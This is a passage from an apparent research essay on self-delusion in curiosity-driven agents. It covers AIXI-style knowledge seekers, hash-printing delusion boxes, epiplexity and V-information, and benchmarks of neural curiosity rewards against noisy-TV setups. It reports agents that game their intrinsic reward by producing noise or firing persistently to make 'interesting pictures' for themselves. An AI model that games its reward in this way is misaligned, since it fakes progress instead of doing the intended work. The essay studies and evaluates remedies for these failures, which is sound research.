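An agent smaller than the world can still be right about parts of it. It can predict a fair coin correctly using the number 0.5, without modeling the air currents. A short program can also describe the laws of a very large world, although a small agent may be unable to run it. The argument from size is stronger for hypotheses that the agent must use to make predictions. For instance, the context trees in MC-AIXI-CTW cannot represent a world in which a percept depends on events from before their memory begins.

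One could also try to build a hypothesis class that includes the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents whose hypotheses cover whole universes, including the agents themselves. Their beliefs come to predict the true universe correctly if they give it some weight at the start, but the paper calls this assumption very powerful.

The more common reply is that a rich class will contain something close to the truth, which keeps the errors small. This is well supported for predictions. *Embedded Agency* gives the standard bound that the mixture's total loss in bits exceeds that of any hypothesis ν by at most −log w(ν), even when every hypothesis is false. In the fair-coin example, the mixture never falls more than 1 bit behind the better of its two hypotheses. With a class as rich as AIXI's, the agent will therefore predict almost as well as any computable predictor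 with a reasonable starting weight.

A richer class also weakens the false attraction. If the agent's two hypotheses are 0.49 and 0.51 and it considers them equally likely, it expects to gain only 0.0003 bits from a toss. But its belief also moves more slowly, and after a million tosses the expected gains again add up to about 22 bits. With hypotheses ten times more accurate, the agent takes a hundred times as long to reach the same false total. This helps an agent with a limited lifetime and many other things to learn. For an agent that has already learned most of what its class allows, even 0.0003 bits may be the largest gain it can expect from any action.

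## Can a bounded agent mistake its own output for news about the world?

A bounded agent can mistake its own output for news about the world if it can write programs whose output it cannot predict. An agent with unlimited computing power can work out everything its own programs will print, so it learns nothing from watching them. A bounded agent may have to watch its programs run to learn what they print, and some measures of knowledge then count that output as a discovery. This can happen even if the agent's model of the delusion box is entirely correct.

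### A box that prints hashes

Suppose the agent uses the delusion box to compute hashes with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into a block of 256 bits, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, but nobody knows a quicker way to predict the hash than to compute it. At each step, the agent picks a new number as a seed. The box applies SHA-256 to the seed, then to the result, and so on a billion times, and displays the last hash. The agent has time to compute only a million hashes per step, so it would need a thousand steps to work out one displayed hash in advance.

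The ideal agent works out the block before it acts, so it gives the correct one a probability of 1. The bounded agent has the same program and seed, but it can do no better than give each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible blocks an equal probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. A real box would be an ordinary computer and would also need time to compute the block, but an agent with equally fast hardware still could not predict the output before it appeared.

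A bounded Shannon agent scores 256 bits at every step, compared with 1 bit from a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off. The Square agent scores just below its maximum of zero, so both agents will keep the box running.

For the information seeker, the result depends on how the agent represents what it has not computed. The program and the seed determine the block, and observing the surroundings would not help to predict it. If the agent treats the output as noise, all its hypotheses give every block a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, and the expected gain is 0. If it treats the output as an unknown fact, with a separate hypothesis for each block that the seed might produce, the block rules out all the hypotheses except those that specified it, and the agent gains 256 bits.

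The KL formula does not determine which of these two representations to use. The second is arguably more accurate, because the agent does learn what that seed produces and can predict the block if it uses the seed again. But there is always another seed to learn about. The agent's total expected gain is limited to its initial uncertainty, but this limit gives little protection because that uncertainty grows by 256 bits with every seed about which the agent has such hypotheses.

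A learning-progress agent, which scores the improvement in its own predictions, does better here. Its error on a new block is 256 bits both before and after training, so its score is zero and it has no incentive to continue. This holds only if the agent measures its error on new blocks, because it could reduce its error on stored blocks by memorising them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that the usual measures of learning progress ignore the size of the model. Compression progress, the measure they prefer, includes it, so memorising a block adds about as many bits to the model as it removes from the error.

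| Agent | Ideal | Bounded, output counts as noise | Bounded, output counts as an unknown fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | −1 | just below 0 | just below 0 |
| Shannon | 0 | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| KL | 0 | 0 | 256 bits |
| Learning progress on new blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ring and Orseau's argument for their own knowledge seeker also fails if the agent allows each hypothesis only a limited running time. They reason that a program sent to the box cannot refute worlds that contain the box, because all these worlds reproduce the program's output. But with a time limit, none of these worlds will finish the billion hashes in time, so an agent that discards every hypothesis that fails to produce the block will discard the true one.

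The program doesn't have to be slow if the agent's predictor is weak. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) gives the digits of π as an example. A very short program generates them all, but a simple statistical learner that looks at a limited number of previous digits, such as the context trees in MC-AIXI-CTW, will do no better than random guessing. An agent that used these trees could have the box print these digits and never learn to predict them, even if another part of the agent had written the program.

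### When hashes spoil other lessons

The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* argues that hashes can also stop a bounded agent from learning something simple. The agent is AIXItl, the approximation to AIXI that relies on proofs about how well each policy will do.

In each round of a game, the agent sees a 512-bit string h and presses one of two buttons, 0 or 1. Then it sees a 256-bit string s whose SHA-512 hash is h. Button 1 always pays a dollar and button 0 pays nothing. The strings don't affect the payment, so the agent should learn to press 1.

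AIXI should manage this, because its best explanation of the past is that every h is the hash of some s, and with unlimited computing power it can check that the current h is a hash too. AIXItl has seen the current h but not its s, so it cannot prove that a suitable s exists, and therefore cannot show that its best explanation of the past also covers the present round.

AIXItl could fall back on the explanation that all the earlier strings were hashes and the current one is random. But this explanation treats the current round as an exception, and an agent that accepts such explanations must also consider others of the same kind. One of them is that the current string is random and the payments are reversed this round. Past rounds are not evidence against this second explanation, because it agrees with all of them. If its program is shorter than the first one's, AIXItl may press 0 in every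 round and never learn that this is a mistake.

A commenter objected that an agent that failed here would also fail if h and s were pure noise. The reply was that AIXItl would treat its inability to prove that h is a hash as reliable evidence that h is not one, and would conclude that the game had changed. The cases do differ, because if the strings were noise, a single explanation would cover the past and the present. In the game with hashes, the noise explanation loses 512 bits to the hash explanation in every completed round because it has to account for h and s separately. AIXItl is then left with explanations that treat the present as special.

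The argument is informal, and whether AIXItl fails depends on which program is shorter. An information seeker built the same way would have a related problem. If it assigned probability 0.9 to "button 1 pays as before" and 0.1 to "the payments are reversed this time", it would expect to gain 0.469 bits of information from a press in every round, however many rounds it had played.

### Information for a bounded observer

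The case for the ideal information seeker also used the data-processing inequality, which holds that an edited observation never carries more information than the original. This step, too, assumes unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaced Shannon's measure of information with one that depends on what the observer can compute.

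They start from a set V of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. Each method f takes an observation x and returns probabilities for the quantity of interest, y. The observer must also be free to ignore x. The remaining uncertainty about y is the lowest average loss that any method in V achieves:

H_V(Y|X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the observer has no x to go on. The usable information, or V-information, that X provides about Y is the difference:

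I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA. Anyone with unlimited time could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain messages are equally informative by Shannon's measure. But a reader with ordinary language skills learns almost nothing from the encrypted message and a lot from the plain one.

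Suppose the inner environment displays an encrypted report about a distant room. The agent has the key but no time to decrypt the report, and the box can decrypt it at once. A bounded information seeker then has a good reason to use the box, because it learns more about the world from the edited observation than from the original. The earlier result that an information seeker never does better by using a box it understands is therefore false for bounded agents. Forbidding the box would deprive the agent of knowledge, so the agent has to judge each program separately.

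V-information may also offer a defence against the hashes. Xu and colleagues prove that if X and Y are independent, neither provides usable information about the other, whatever V is. The hash of a seed the agent made up is independent of whether a lamp in the next room is on. An agent that valued only usable information about the lamp would therefore gain nothing from the hashes. The designer would have to specify which quantities belong to the outside world, much as Hibbard wanted to compute utility from a model of the environment.

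The agent would also have to estimate the score from data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of such estimates. If the prediction methods never give either state of the lamp a probability below 5%, the bound after 10,000 samples, at 95% confidence, still allows an error of 0.23 bits plus a term that grows with the flexibility of V. So an agent with very flexible prediction methods could find a connection between the hashes and the lamp where there is none.

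### Randomness and structure

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide the information in data into what a bounded observer can learn and what will continue to look random to it. They consider all programs P that can calculate probabilities for the data X within a time limit T, and select the one that minimises

length of P in bits + average of log 1/P(X).

The length of the selected program is the data's epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity), and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. A string of n fair coin flips has an entropy of n bits and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to all strings. A string of alternating zeros and ones has little of either.

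Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator looks like coin flips by this measure. Such a generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no reasonably fast test can distinguish from true randomness. The existence of these generators is a conjecture, but modern cryptography depends on it. If a generator stretches 256 random bits into a million, the output's Shannon entropy is still 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and its epiplexity is close to zero.

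The bounded Shannon agent is attracted to the hash box because it is effectively rewarded for time-bounded entropy. An agent rewarded for epiplexity would ignore the box. But Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity for choosing training data and did not test it as a reward for an agent.

Their theorem is about an observer that does not have the seed, but an agent that programs its own box has it. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a paper on market models, points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. But the code helps only if the learner has time to run it. The agent with the billion hashes does not, so it can predict nothing about the next block even though it knows the whole program.

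### Patterns that are hard but learnable

Hashes are useless to a learning-progress agent because they contain no pattern it can find. A box could also show patterns that take effort to learn. Finzi and colleagues studied examples using cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 ticks, given its random starting state.

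The models learned Rule 15 almost at once because its patterns are simple and repetitive. They made no progress on Rule 30. Rule 54 produces shapes that travel along the row and collide, and the models improved on it slowly throughout training. Rule 54 therefore had high epiplexity, while the other two had very little.

A learning-progress agent that put Rule 54 into its delusion box would have something to learn for a long time. An information seeker with hypotheses about the travelling shapes would also gain information. Unlike the agent that watches noise, both would make real progress, because they would learn how the shapes move and what happens when they meet. But they would learn nothing about the world outside the box.

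An agent with enough computing power could apply the rule 48 times and skip all of this. Finzi and colleagues observed something similar with a model that could work through the intermediate states step by step. With little computing power, it did worse than a model that predicted the final state directly and relied on a growing collection of facts about the shapes. Above a certain threshold, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped, probably because it had found the simple rule. But a more powerful agent could also set the box to run for more ticks, and computing the result directly would again take more computing power than the agent had.

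An agent may even find it easier to learn from patterns it makes itself than from the real world. Finzi and colleagues estimate that over 99% of the information in one large set of small photographs is random detail, such as exact pixel values. An agent can choose a program that leaves out such detail and suits its current abilities. If it scores itself on how much it learns per step, it might well prefer the box, though Finzi and colleagues did not test an agent with this choice.

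### Is it a mistake to be curious about one's own patterns?

Schmidhuber, who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, defines curiosity as the desire to "create or discover" data with regularities that the observer did not yet know. Data is interesting while the observer is learning to compress it better. The observer is therefore bored by a dark room, which it can already compress, and by a screen of white noise, which it can never learn to compress.

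On this view, it doesn't matter whether the observer found the pattern or made it. Schmidhuber argues that painters, composers and pure mathematicians all create data with surprising regularities, and that physicists do much the same when they design experiments. He describes how rewarding it was to find simple geometric rules for two of his own drawings after hundreds of failed attempts. Anyone who considers Rule 54 in a delusion box a waste of time would therefore have to explain why pure mathematics is worthwhile.

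AlphaZero supports his position. Given only the rules, it became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues point out that, by the standards of Shannon's theory, it learned next to nothing, since the rules and the training procedure are short. Yet its network stores megabytes of information about how to play. They also report an earlier finding that models trained on automata of the same class as Rule 54 did better on other tasks than models trained on simpler or more random rules. But they stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the learned structure will be relevant to a particular task.

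Critics of Schmidhuber's proposal object that an agent could manufacture compression progress without learning anything worthwhile. It could build a device that picks a random 256-bit key, encrypts a million zeros with it and displays the result. Without the key, the agent would need about a million bits to store the output. Once the device reveals the key, the agent can store the same data as "a million zeros, encrypted with this key" in only a few hundred bits, saving almost a million. The device can then repeat this with a new key.

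This agent would not stop out of boredom. Schmidhuber's observer loses interest in data that seems likely to remain incompressible, but it would learn from experience that the key always arrives. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the chance of a further breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, which would lead an agent away from dead ends, but the device produces a breakthrough on schedule. An ideal information seeker would gain nothing from the device, because all its hypotheses would imply that each new key is random.

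Herrmann and Schmidhuber distinguish three cases when a system adds a new object to what it has stored. The object may look random, be compressible on its own, or be related to the stored material, so that each helps compress the other. They consider the last case the most interesting, but their measure also counts progress on objects that are compressible only on their own, such as the encrypted zeros.

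An agent could instead score only the bits it saves by compressing its record of the outside world. The encrypted zeros would then be worthless, while mathematics would count once it helped to explain real observations. This would be too strict for an agent meant to collect skills and ideas for later use, but closer to what the designer wants from an agent meant to learn about its surroundings. For the second kind of agent, a steady preference for Rule 54 over the world would be self-delusion in the sense used here.

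### Treating one's own actions as evidence

An agent's own output can also make it too certain. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes this error in sequence models, such as language models, which learn from records to predict what comes next. If such a model acts by following its own predictions, it may treat its own actions as evidence about the world. The literature also calls this "self-delusion", though it requires neither a delusion box nor a desire for knowledge.

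In their main example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. A model learns from records of an expert who always knows where the prize is and opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew. When the model watches the expert open box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there:

P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

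Now the model has to choose a box itself. It assigns each box a probability of ½ and picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like the expert's, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that box 1 contains the prize. If it had picked box 2, it would have been equally certain about box 2, even though the true probability is ½ in both cases.

The mistake is that the expert's choice depended on where the prize was and the model's choice did not. Ortega and colleagues correct it by treating the model's own action as an intervention, which statisticians write as do(a). An intervention says nothing about its hidden causes, so the belief about the prize stays where it was:

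P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = P(prize in 1) = ½.

The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. But an information seeker that made this error would record a gain of 1 bit as soon as it chose a box, even though only looking inside provides that bit. It would then expect to gain nothing by looking.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice between five slot machines. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, playing a machine multiplies its odds of being the best, relative to any other machine, by 6, while a failure to pay divides those odds by only 3. The probability the model assigns to that machine being the best therefore rises from 20% to 33% after it plays the machine and wins nothing. With the correction,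 the probability falls to about 8%.

In two of the three uncorrected runs shown, the model settled on the wrong machine. In one of these, it played the same machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. In all three corrected runs, the model tried several machines and then mostly played the best one.

AIXI and the knowledge seekers derived from it avoid this error because their hypotheses assign probabilities only to percepts, not to actions. A sequence model has to learn to treat the two differently. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model predicts the expert's next action and then takes its own. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals the right action, and the training penalises the model for giving that action a low probability. This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. When they wrote, no one knew how to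 get the same result from recorded demonstrations alone. They expect the error to be small where observations quickly reveal the hidden facts.

Ortega and colleagues' correction covers a model's actions but not observations that the model has fabricated. Suppose that in the training records, the caption "the lamp is on" appeared only after somebody had checked the lamp. If an agent had a delusion box display this caption, the trained model would receive it as an observation and treat it as evidence about the lamp. To avoid this, the model would have to treat the observation itself as an intervention, and they note that their training does not teach it to do so.

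## Are neural curiosity agents captured by noise, and do the remedies work?

Noise easily captures neural agents that are rewarded for their prediction errors. Agents rewarded for estimated information gain or learning progress usually resist noise better in tests, though each estimate fails in its own way. In nearly all of these tests, the experimenters supplied the noise and the agent could at most switch it on, so the results provide little evidence about agents that can compose their own observations.

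The Bayesian agents kept a list of hypotheses with a weight for each, whereas a neural network makes predictions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes a little at a time to reduce the error. The network has no exact counterpart to the mixture or to the entropy of the agent's beliefs, so designers replace them with quantities that can be computed from the network. The agent receives these quantities as an intrinsic reward, often in addition to an ordinary task reward.

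### Rewards for prediction error

The oldest substitute is the error itself, which Schmidhuber proposed as a reward in 1991. Pathak and colleagues adapted the idea to images in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). One network, φ, condenses each image x into a list of numbers called features. Another, the forward model f, predicts the features of the next image from the current features and the action. The reward is the squared error:

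rₜ = ‖f(φ(xₜ), aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖².

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that squared prediction error is the surprisal, −log p, of a prediction shaped like a bell curve of fixed width. An agent rewarded for this error is therefore a kind of Shannon agent, with a single network's prediction in place of the mixture. However, its reward does not measure the number of bits it observes. Suppose the agent directly predicts a screen of 1,000 pixels, each 0 or 1. If one fair coin turns the whole screen black or white, the best prediction is ½ for every pixel and the total error is 250. If each pixel follows its own fair coin, the error is also 250, although the screen now shows 1,000 bits instead of one.

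Pathak and colleagues predicted the features φ of the next image rather than its pixels. They trained φ together with an inverse model, which infers the agent's action from two successive images, so the features keep whatever helps to identify the action. A lamp that flickers by itself reveals nothing about the action, so the features can leave it out. But if the agent's action makes the lamp flicker, the flicker is good evidence of the action, and training favors features that keep it.

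Curiosity of this kind works surprisingly well in games. Burda and colleagues used it as the only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With inverse-model features, the agent outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers suggest that game designers arrange levels so that novelty and progress coincide. In *Breakout*, for instance, every brick the ball removes leaves a less familiar pattern, while losing the last life brings back the familiar starting wall.

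### The television in the maze

Where outcomes are random, the expected squared error has two parts:

expected error = variance of the outcome + squared distance between the prediction and the average outcome.

Training can reduce only the part of the prediction error that comes from an imperfect model. An agent with a perfect model is still rewarded for the variance in what it observes, so it should seek out the most random thing it can find. The noisy-TV problem is named after the usual thought experiment, a television that shows noise.

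Burda and colleagues did not see this effect in the games, so they built a nine-room maze to produce it. The agent starts in the room furthest from the goal and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It can move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. With only this reward, the agent never found the goal. With a curiosity reward added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel.

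Learning slowed drastically, both with inverse-model features and with features from a network that keeps its random starting parameters. Agents trained for long enough sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. However, they were also rewarded for reaching the goal, which gave them an incentive to leave the screen. A purely curious agent would presumably have more trouble leaving it.

The agent itself produces the randomness here. Burda and colleagues conclude that such an agent "can reward itself without making any actual progress". This resembles a very limited delusion box, because the agent controls when the picture changes but not what it shows.

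In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) came across similar behaviour without a television. They trained an agent with Pathak and colleagues' reward in randomly generated 3D mazes, where one of its nine actions was to fire. The tasks only required navigation, but the agent learned to fire persistently, in their words "creating interesting pictures for itself". This is perhaps the more worrying of the two cases, because an ordinary action in an ordinary environment was enough to capture the agent.

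Their remedy is to reward only observations that take some effort to reach. A network learns to judge whether one observation lies within k steps of another. The agent stores distinctive observations in a memory, and its bonus is

b = α(β − C),

where C is close to 1 if the current observation is easy to reach from one in memory, and α and β are constants. Every channel of a television is one step from every other, so changing channels should soon earn nothing. In mazes with very sparse rewards, this agent reached the goal at least twice as often as the one with the prediction-error reward. With no task reward at all, it covered at least four times as much ground.

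Distance is a crude measure of knowledge, however. The agent would also ignore a machine that displayed a different true fact at each press of a button, because each fact would be as easy to reach as a new picture on the television. The remedy also needs a network that recognises new pictures as easy to reach, which is harder if the supply of pictures is endless.

### Random network distillation

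Another early remedy keeps the prediction error but changes the question. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give a network f random parameters and never train it. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the output of f on the observations that the agent encounters. The reward is the remaining error:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

In random network distillation (RND), the agent predicts a value that depends only on the current observation, instead of predicting what happens next, so chance plays no part in the correct answer. The error becomes small after many similar observations, so a large error indicates something new.

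Burda and colleagues distinguish four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the target, a model that cannot represent the target, and training that fails to find the best parameters. They argue that RND removes the second and third, because the target f is deterministic and the predictor f̂ can be the same type of network. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards may be hundreds of steps apart, an agent trained only on the RND reward consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms. When the game's own reward was added, the best agent often found 22.

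But a screen of 200 random black-and-white pixels practically never shows the agent the same picture twice, so f̂ must reproduce f on inputs it has not seen. Its error will fall only as far as it can generalise. If f̂ generalised perfectly, the agent would lose all curiosity, even about rooms it had never entered. Burda and colleagues discuss this possibility and report that, in a test with handwritten digits, ordinary training did not generalise that well.

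RND also measures uncertainty about a made-up function rather than about the world. Suppose an unfamiliar switch moves the agent between two rooms it knows well, following a rule the agent could learn. An information seeker would try the switch repeatedly. RND gives almost no reward for doing so, because both rooms are familiar.

### Measuring changes in belief

VIME, short for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, stays closer to the theory. Houthooft and colleagues proposed it in 2016. Its network has a bell curve for each parameter instead of a single value, and these curves together represent the agent's beliefs. After an observation, the agent updates the curves and receives the reward

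r = KL(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs).

Inq uses the same measure, and when updating is exact, the measure's average is the information seeker's expected gain. But VIME's updating is approximate, because it treats each parameter separately, ignoring the connections between them, and stops training before it has found the best curves.

This matters when the agent watches noise. An exact Bayesian who already knows that a screen is random does not change any beliefs on seeing another picture, but training a neural agent on that picture may still shift its parameters. If each new picture shifts 10,000 parameters by a tenth of a standard deviation each without making the agent any more certain, the reward is about 72 bits per step. As with Inq, shifts back and forth add to the total reward instead of cancelling. VIME also takes a lot of computation, and Hou, An and Du (2025) note in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*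 that methods of this type are hard to scale to images.

Some agents instead measure how much their belief about the current situation changes. DreamerV3 has a learned world model that summarises each situation in an internal state. The model predicts this state before an observation arrives and revises the prediction afterwards. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) uses the KL divergence between the revised and the original prediction as the information gain.

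That is information about which state the world is in, and it may teach the agent nothing about how the world works. Suppose the internal state records which of the 1,024 random patterns appears on the screen described earlier. The revision raises the probability of one pattern from 1/1,024 to 1, so the reward is 10 bits at every step, the same as for a Shannon agent. Although the reward is named after the information seeker's, it leaves the agent open to capture by noise, as an entropy seeker is.

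Mantiuk and colleagues also built a simpler agent that counts where each action leads and calculates expected gain from the counts. They placed it in a grid with lava, which ends an episode, and slippery ice, where the agent moves unpredictably. It discovered more of the grid than agents with other rewards, but it kept returning to the ice and often slid into the lava.

They describe this as a failure to recognise that experience cannot remove the randomness of ice. I would not attribute all of it to the reward, because the agent starts without knowing the probabilities and needs many visits to learn them.

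If an ice cell leads to two places with equal probability, another visit is worth about 0.006 bits of information after 10 visits and 0.00007 bits after 100, ignoring the tiny probabilities the agent gives to other outcomes. The ideal information seeker would therefore visit the ice for a while too. Its only reason to avoid lava would be the learning it would miss.

### Disagreement and learned noise

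Instead of representing beliefs explicitly, one can train several networks on the same task and compare their predictions. The reward is the variance among them:

r = Varᵢ[fᵢ(s, a)].

Once all the networks have learned the average picture on a noisy screen, their predictions agree and the reward for disagreement vanishes. Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) looks for this disagreement in futures that it simulates with a learned world model. It can therefore value an action before taking it, as the ideal agent does with expected gain, whereas prediction error can be measured only afterwards.

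In the formula for a learned model of dynamics, ½ log (1 + σ²/s²), ensemble disagreement corresponds to the variance σ² but leaves out the noise s². If σ² is 1, a measurement with a noise variance of 1 gives 0.5 bits of information, and one with a noise variance of 100 gives 0.007 bits. An agent rewarded for disagreement gets the same reward for both, so it may spend time on questions that are answerable in principle but take very many measurements.

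The networks' predictions also take time to converge. If the networks predict the next picture from the current one, and the current one is random as well, each prediction starts from a new input, so their disagreement may persist. If the networks are too similar, however, they can all make the same wrong prediction about a place the agent hasn't explored. The agent then has no more incentive to explore that place than an information seeker whose hypotheses all agree.

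The Aleatoric Mapping Agent, or AMA, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs only one network. The network predicts both the next observation and the variance Σ that it expects from noise, and the agent subtracts the noise from its error:

r = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖² − λΣ(s, a).

If λ is 1 and the estimate is right, the reward is only the distance between the prediction and the average outcome, which training can reduce. But the network has to learn Σ from the same errors that Σ is meant to explain. On a screen with 200 random pixels, the true noise is 50, so an estimate that is 10% too low leaves a reward of 5 at every step until the estimate improves. The network may also mistake a difficult but learnable pattern for noise, and the agent would then leave before learning it.

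### Learning progress

Learning-progress methods reward the fall in error that training produces. The simplest version, also due to Schmidhuber, compares the error on an observation before and after one training step:

r = error before the step − error after the step.

An agent should earn nothing from noise, since nobody can get better at predicting it. But the reward compares the network's errors on the same observation before and after training on it. Suppose the network predicts ½ for each of 200 random pixels. The distance between its prediction and the picture is 7.07. If the training step removes a tenth of this distance, the agent earns 0.71, even though that picture will not come back. It can earn about as much from the next random picture.

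Hou and colleagues avoid this in their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). A second network learns what error the previous version of the model would typically make in a given situation. The agent then compares this expectation with the current model's error on a new observation:

r = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model.

On noise, both terms are about equal. Hou and colleagues assume bell-curve noise and a model whose fit depends only on its average squared error. Under these assumptions, they prove that the reward is at least a constant fraction of the information gained about the model's parameters, and that it is zero exactly when that gain is zero. This is only a lower bound on the reward, so a large reward need not mean that the agent has learned a lot.

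Because of the logarithm, halving an error earns the same reward whether the error was large or tiny. If a delusion box printed zeros and each round of training halved the model's error, the agent could in theory keep earning the same reward for increasingly pointless precision. This seems less of a problem in practice, since LPM's reward reached zero after about 150 steps in a test where one digit was always followed by an identical picture.

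The same test included a digit followed by a random picture of another digit. LPM's reward for this also reached zero after about 150 steps. AMA's took about 400, and until then AMA rewarded the two cases differently. EDT, which rewards observations that are far in time from remembered ones, as Savinov and colleagues' remedy does, continued to favour the random pictures.

### Noise that replaces the whole observation

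Hou and colleagues then tested LPM in a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall in the middle room displayed random pixels. In another, the idle action replaced the agent's entire view with a randomly chosen photograph. The second version is closer to Ring and Orseau's box than a television in the corner, because the agent can choose to cut itself off from the world.

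Averaged over ten runs, LPM covered 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method. Its average over all three versions of the maze was 1,348, which implies about 1,269 in the version without noise, where EDT did slightly better. LPM's overall lead over the second-best method was 7.6%. Oddly, LPM covered more places with noise than without it, which is a reason for some caution about small differences.

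Another test used a car that must build up speed to climb a hill. The agent had an extra control, and setting it above zero froze the car and showed the agent random numbers instead of the car's position and speed. The table shows the percentage of possible situations that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12% |
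| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33% |
| Distance in time (EDT) | 82.2 | 53.5 | 35% |
| Episodic bonus with a learned distance (EME) | 89.2 | 32.5 | 64% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 39% |
| Error minus learned noise (AMA) | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60% |
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 86% |

With noise added, the prediction-error agent went from among the best to the worst. Its inverse-model features did not protect it, as expected when the agent's own action causes the noise. LPM's exploration fell the least, but four other methods explored more when there was no noise. With noise, LPM led the ensemble by less than one standard error, so we can't tell from five runs which is better.

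Some of the loss is also mechanical. An agent that set the extra control at random might leave the car frozen half the time, even if the random numbers didn't attract it. A baseline agent that acted at random would have helped separate the two effects.

In Atari games where idle actions brought up random photographs, LPM's score fell by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down* and rose by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME, the strongest method in the unmodified *Space Invaders*, lost its entire score. These agents also received the games' own rewards, so the scores reflect both curiosity and skill.

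### Half a world of noise

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, began with a different question. They wanted to reward an agent for improving its predictions about everything it had visited so far, including places it had left long ago. Checking the whole history at every step would take far too much computation. But if the agent does not discount the future, the improvements for each visited transition add up to a simple difference:

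error when the agent visited − error at the end of training.

The errors in between cancel out. The agent cannot know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it. As a substitute for the final error, the critic trains on the error that remains right after each training step. The reward is the current error minus the critic's prediction. For pure noise, the two should soon be equal, making the reward zero.

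The test world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each with a picture of 200 black-and-white pixels. Each cell in one half of the grid always shows the same picture, while the pixels in the other half are random at each visit. The agent starts on the noisy side, next to the boundary. Its model receives the cell's position and predicts the picture. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured the model's error on the 450 cells with fixed pictures, averaged over five runs.

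| Reward | Error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Current error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |
| Current error minus the critic's prediction | 1.86 |
| RND, given the cell's position | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND, given the picture | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

Guessing ½ for every pixel would give an error of 7.07. The prediction-error agent therefore ended up with practically no knowledge of half its world, because it had hardly visited that half. RND did nearly as badly when its input was the pictures, which are new at every visit to a noisy cell. It did reasonably well when its input was only the position. Its claimed ability to avoid randomness evidently depends on keeping the randomness out of its input.

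The critic beat the better version of RND by about six standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In the last 5,000 steps, the critic's agent spent 71% of the time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement and 95% for an agent that knew the true noise level. One-step learning progress did far better than prediction error but worse than random movement.

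Visit counts also did badly, although they do not depend on the pictures and so cannot reward noise for its own sake. Something other than capture by noise must therefore have contributed to the differences, such as how quickly each agent could learn to act on its reward. Bhaskara and Wang note that random movement was also a strong competitor because the grid has no walls.

Bhaskara and Wang describe the critic as self-correcting. If it underestimates the noise in a cell, the reward stays high, the agent returns, and the critic gets more data. An overestimate is not corrected this way, because the agent stops visiting the learnable cell and the critic gets no more data about it unless neighbouring cells supply some. In the experiment, the critic's noise estimates for learnable cells rose at first, then fell as the model improved, so the error was temporary. They have not yet tried the method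 outside this grid.

### Does resistance to noise make a better model?

Noise tests measure whether an agent wastes time on noise, but not whether it learns anything useful with the time it saves. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards by giving each to a DreamerV3 agent and then testing how well its world model supported later tasks, including moving simulated bodies and playing Craftax, a game about gathering resources and making tools.

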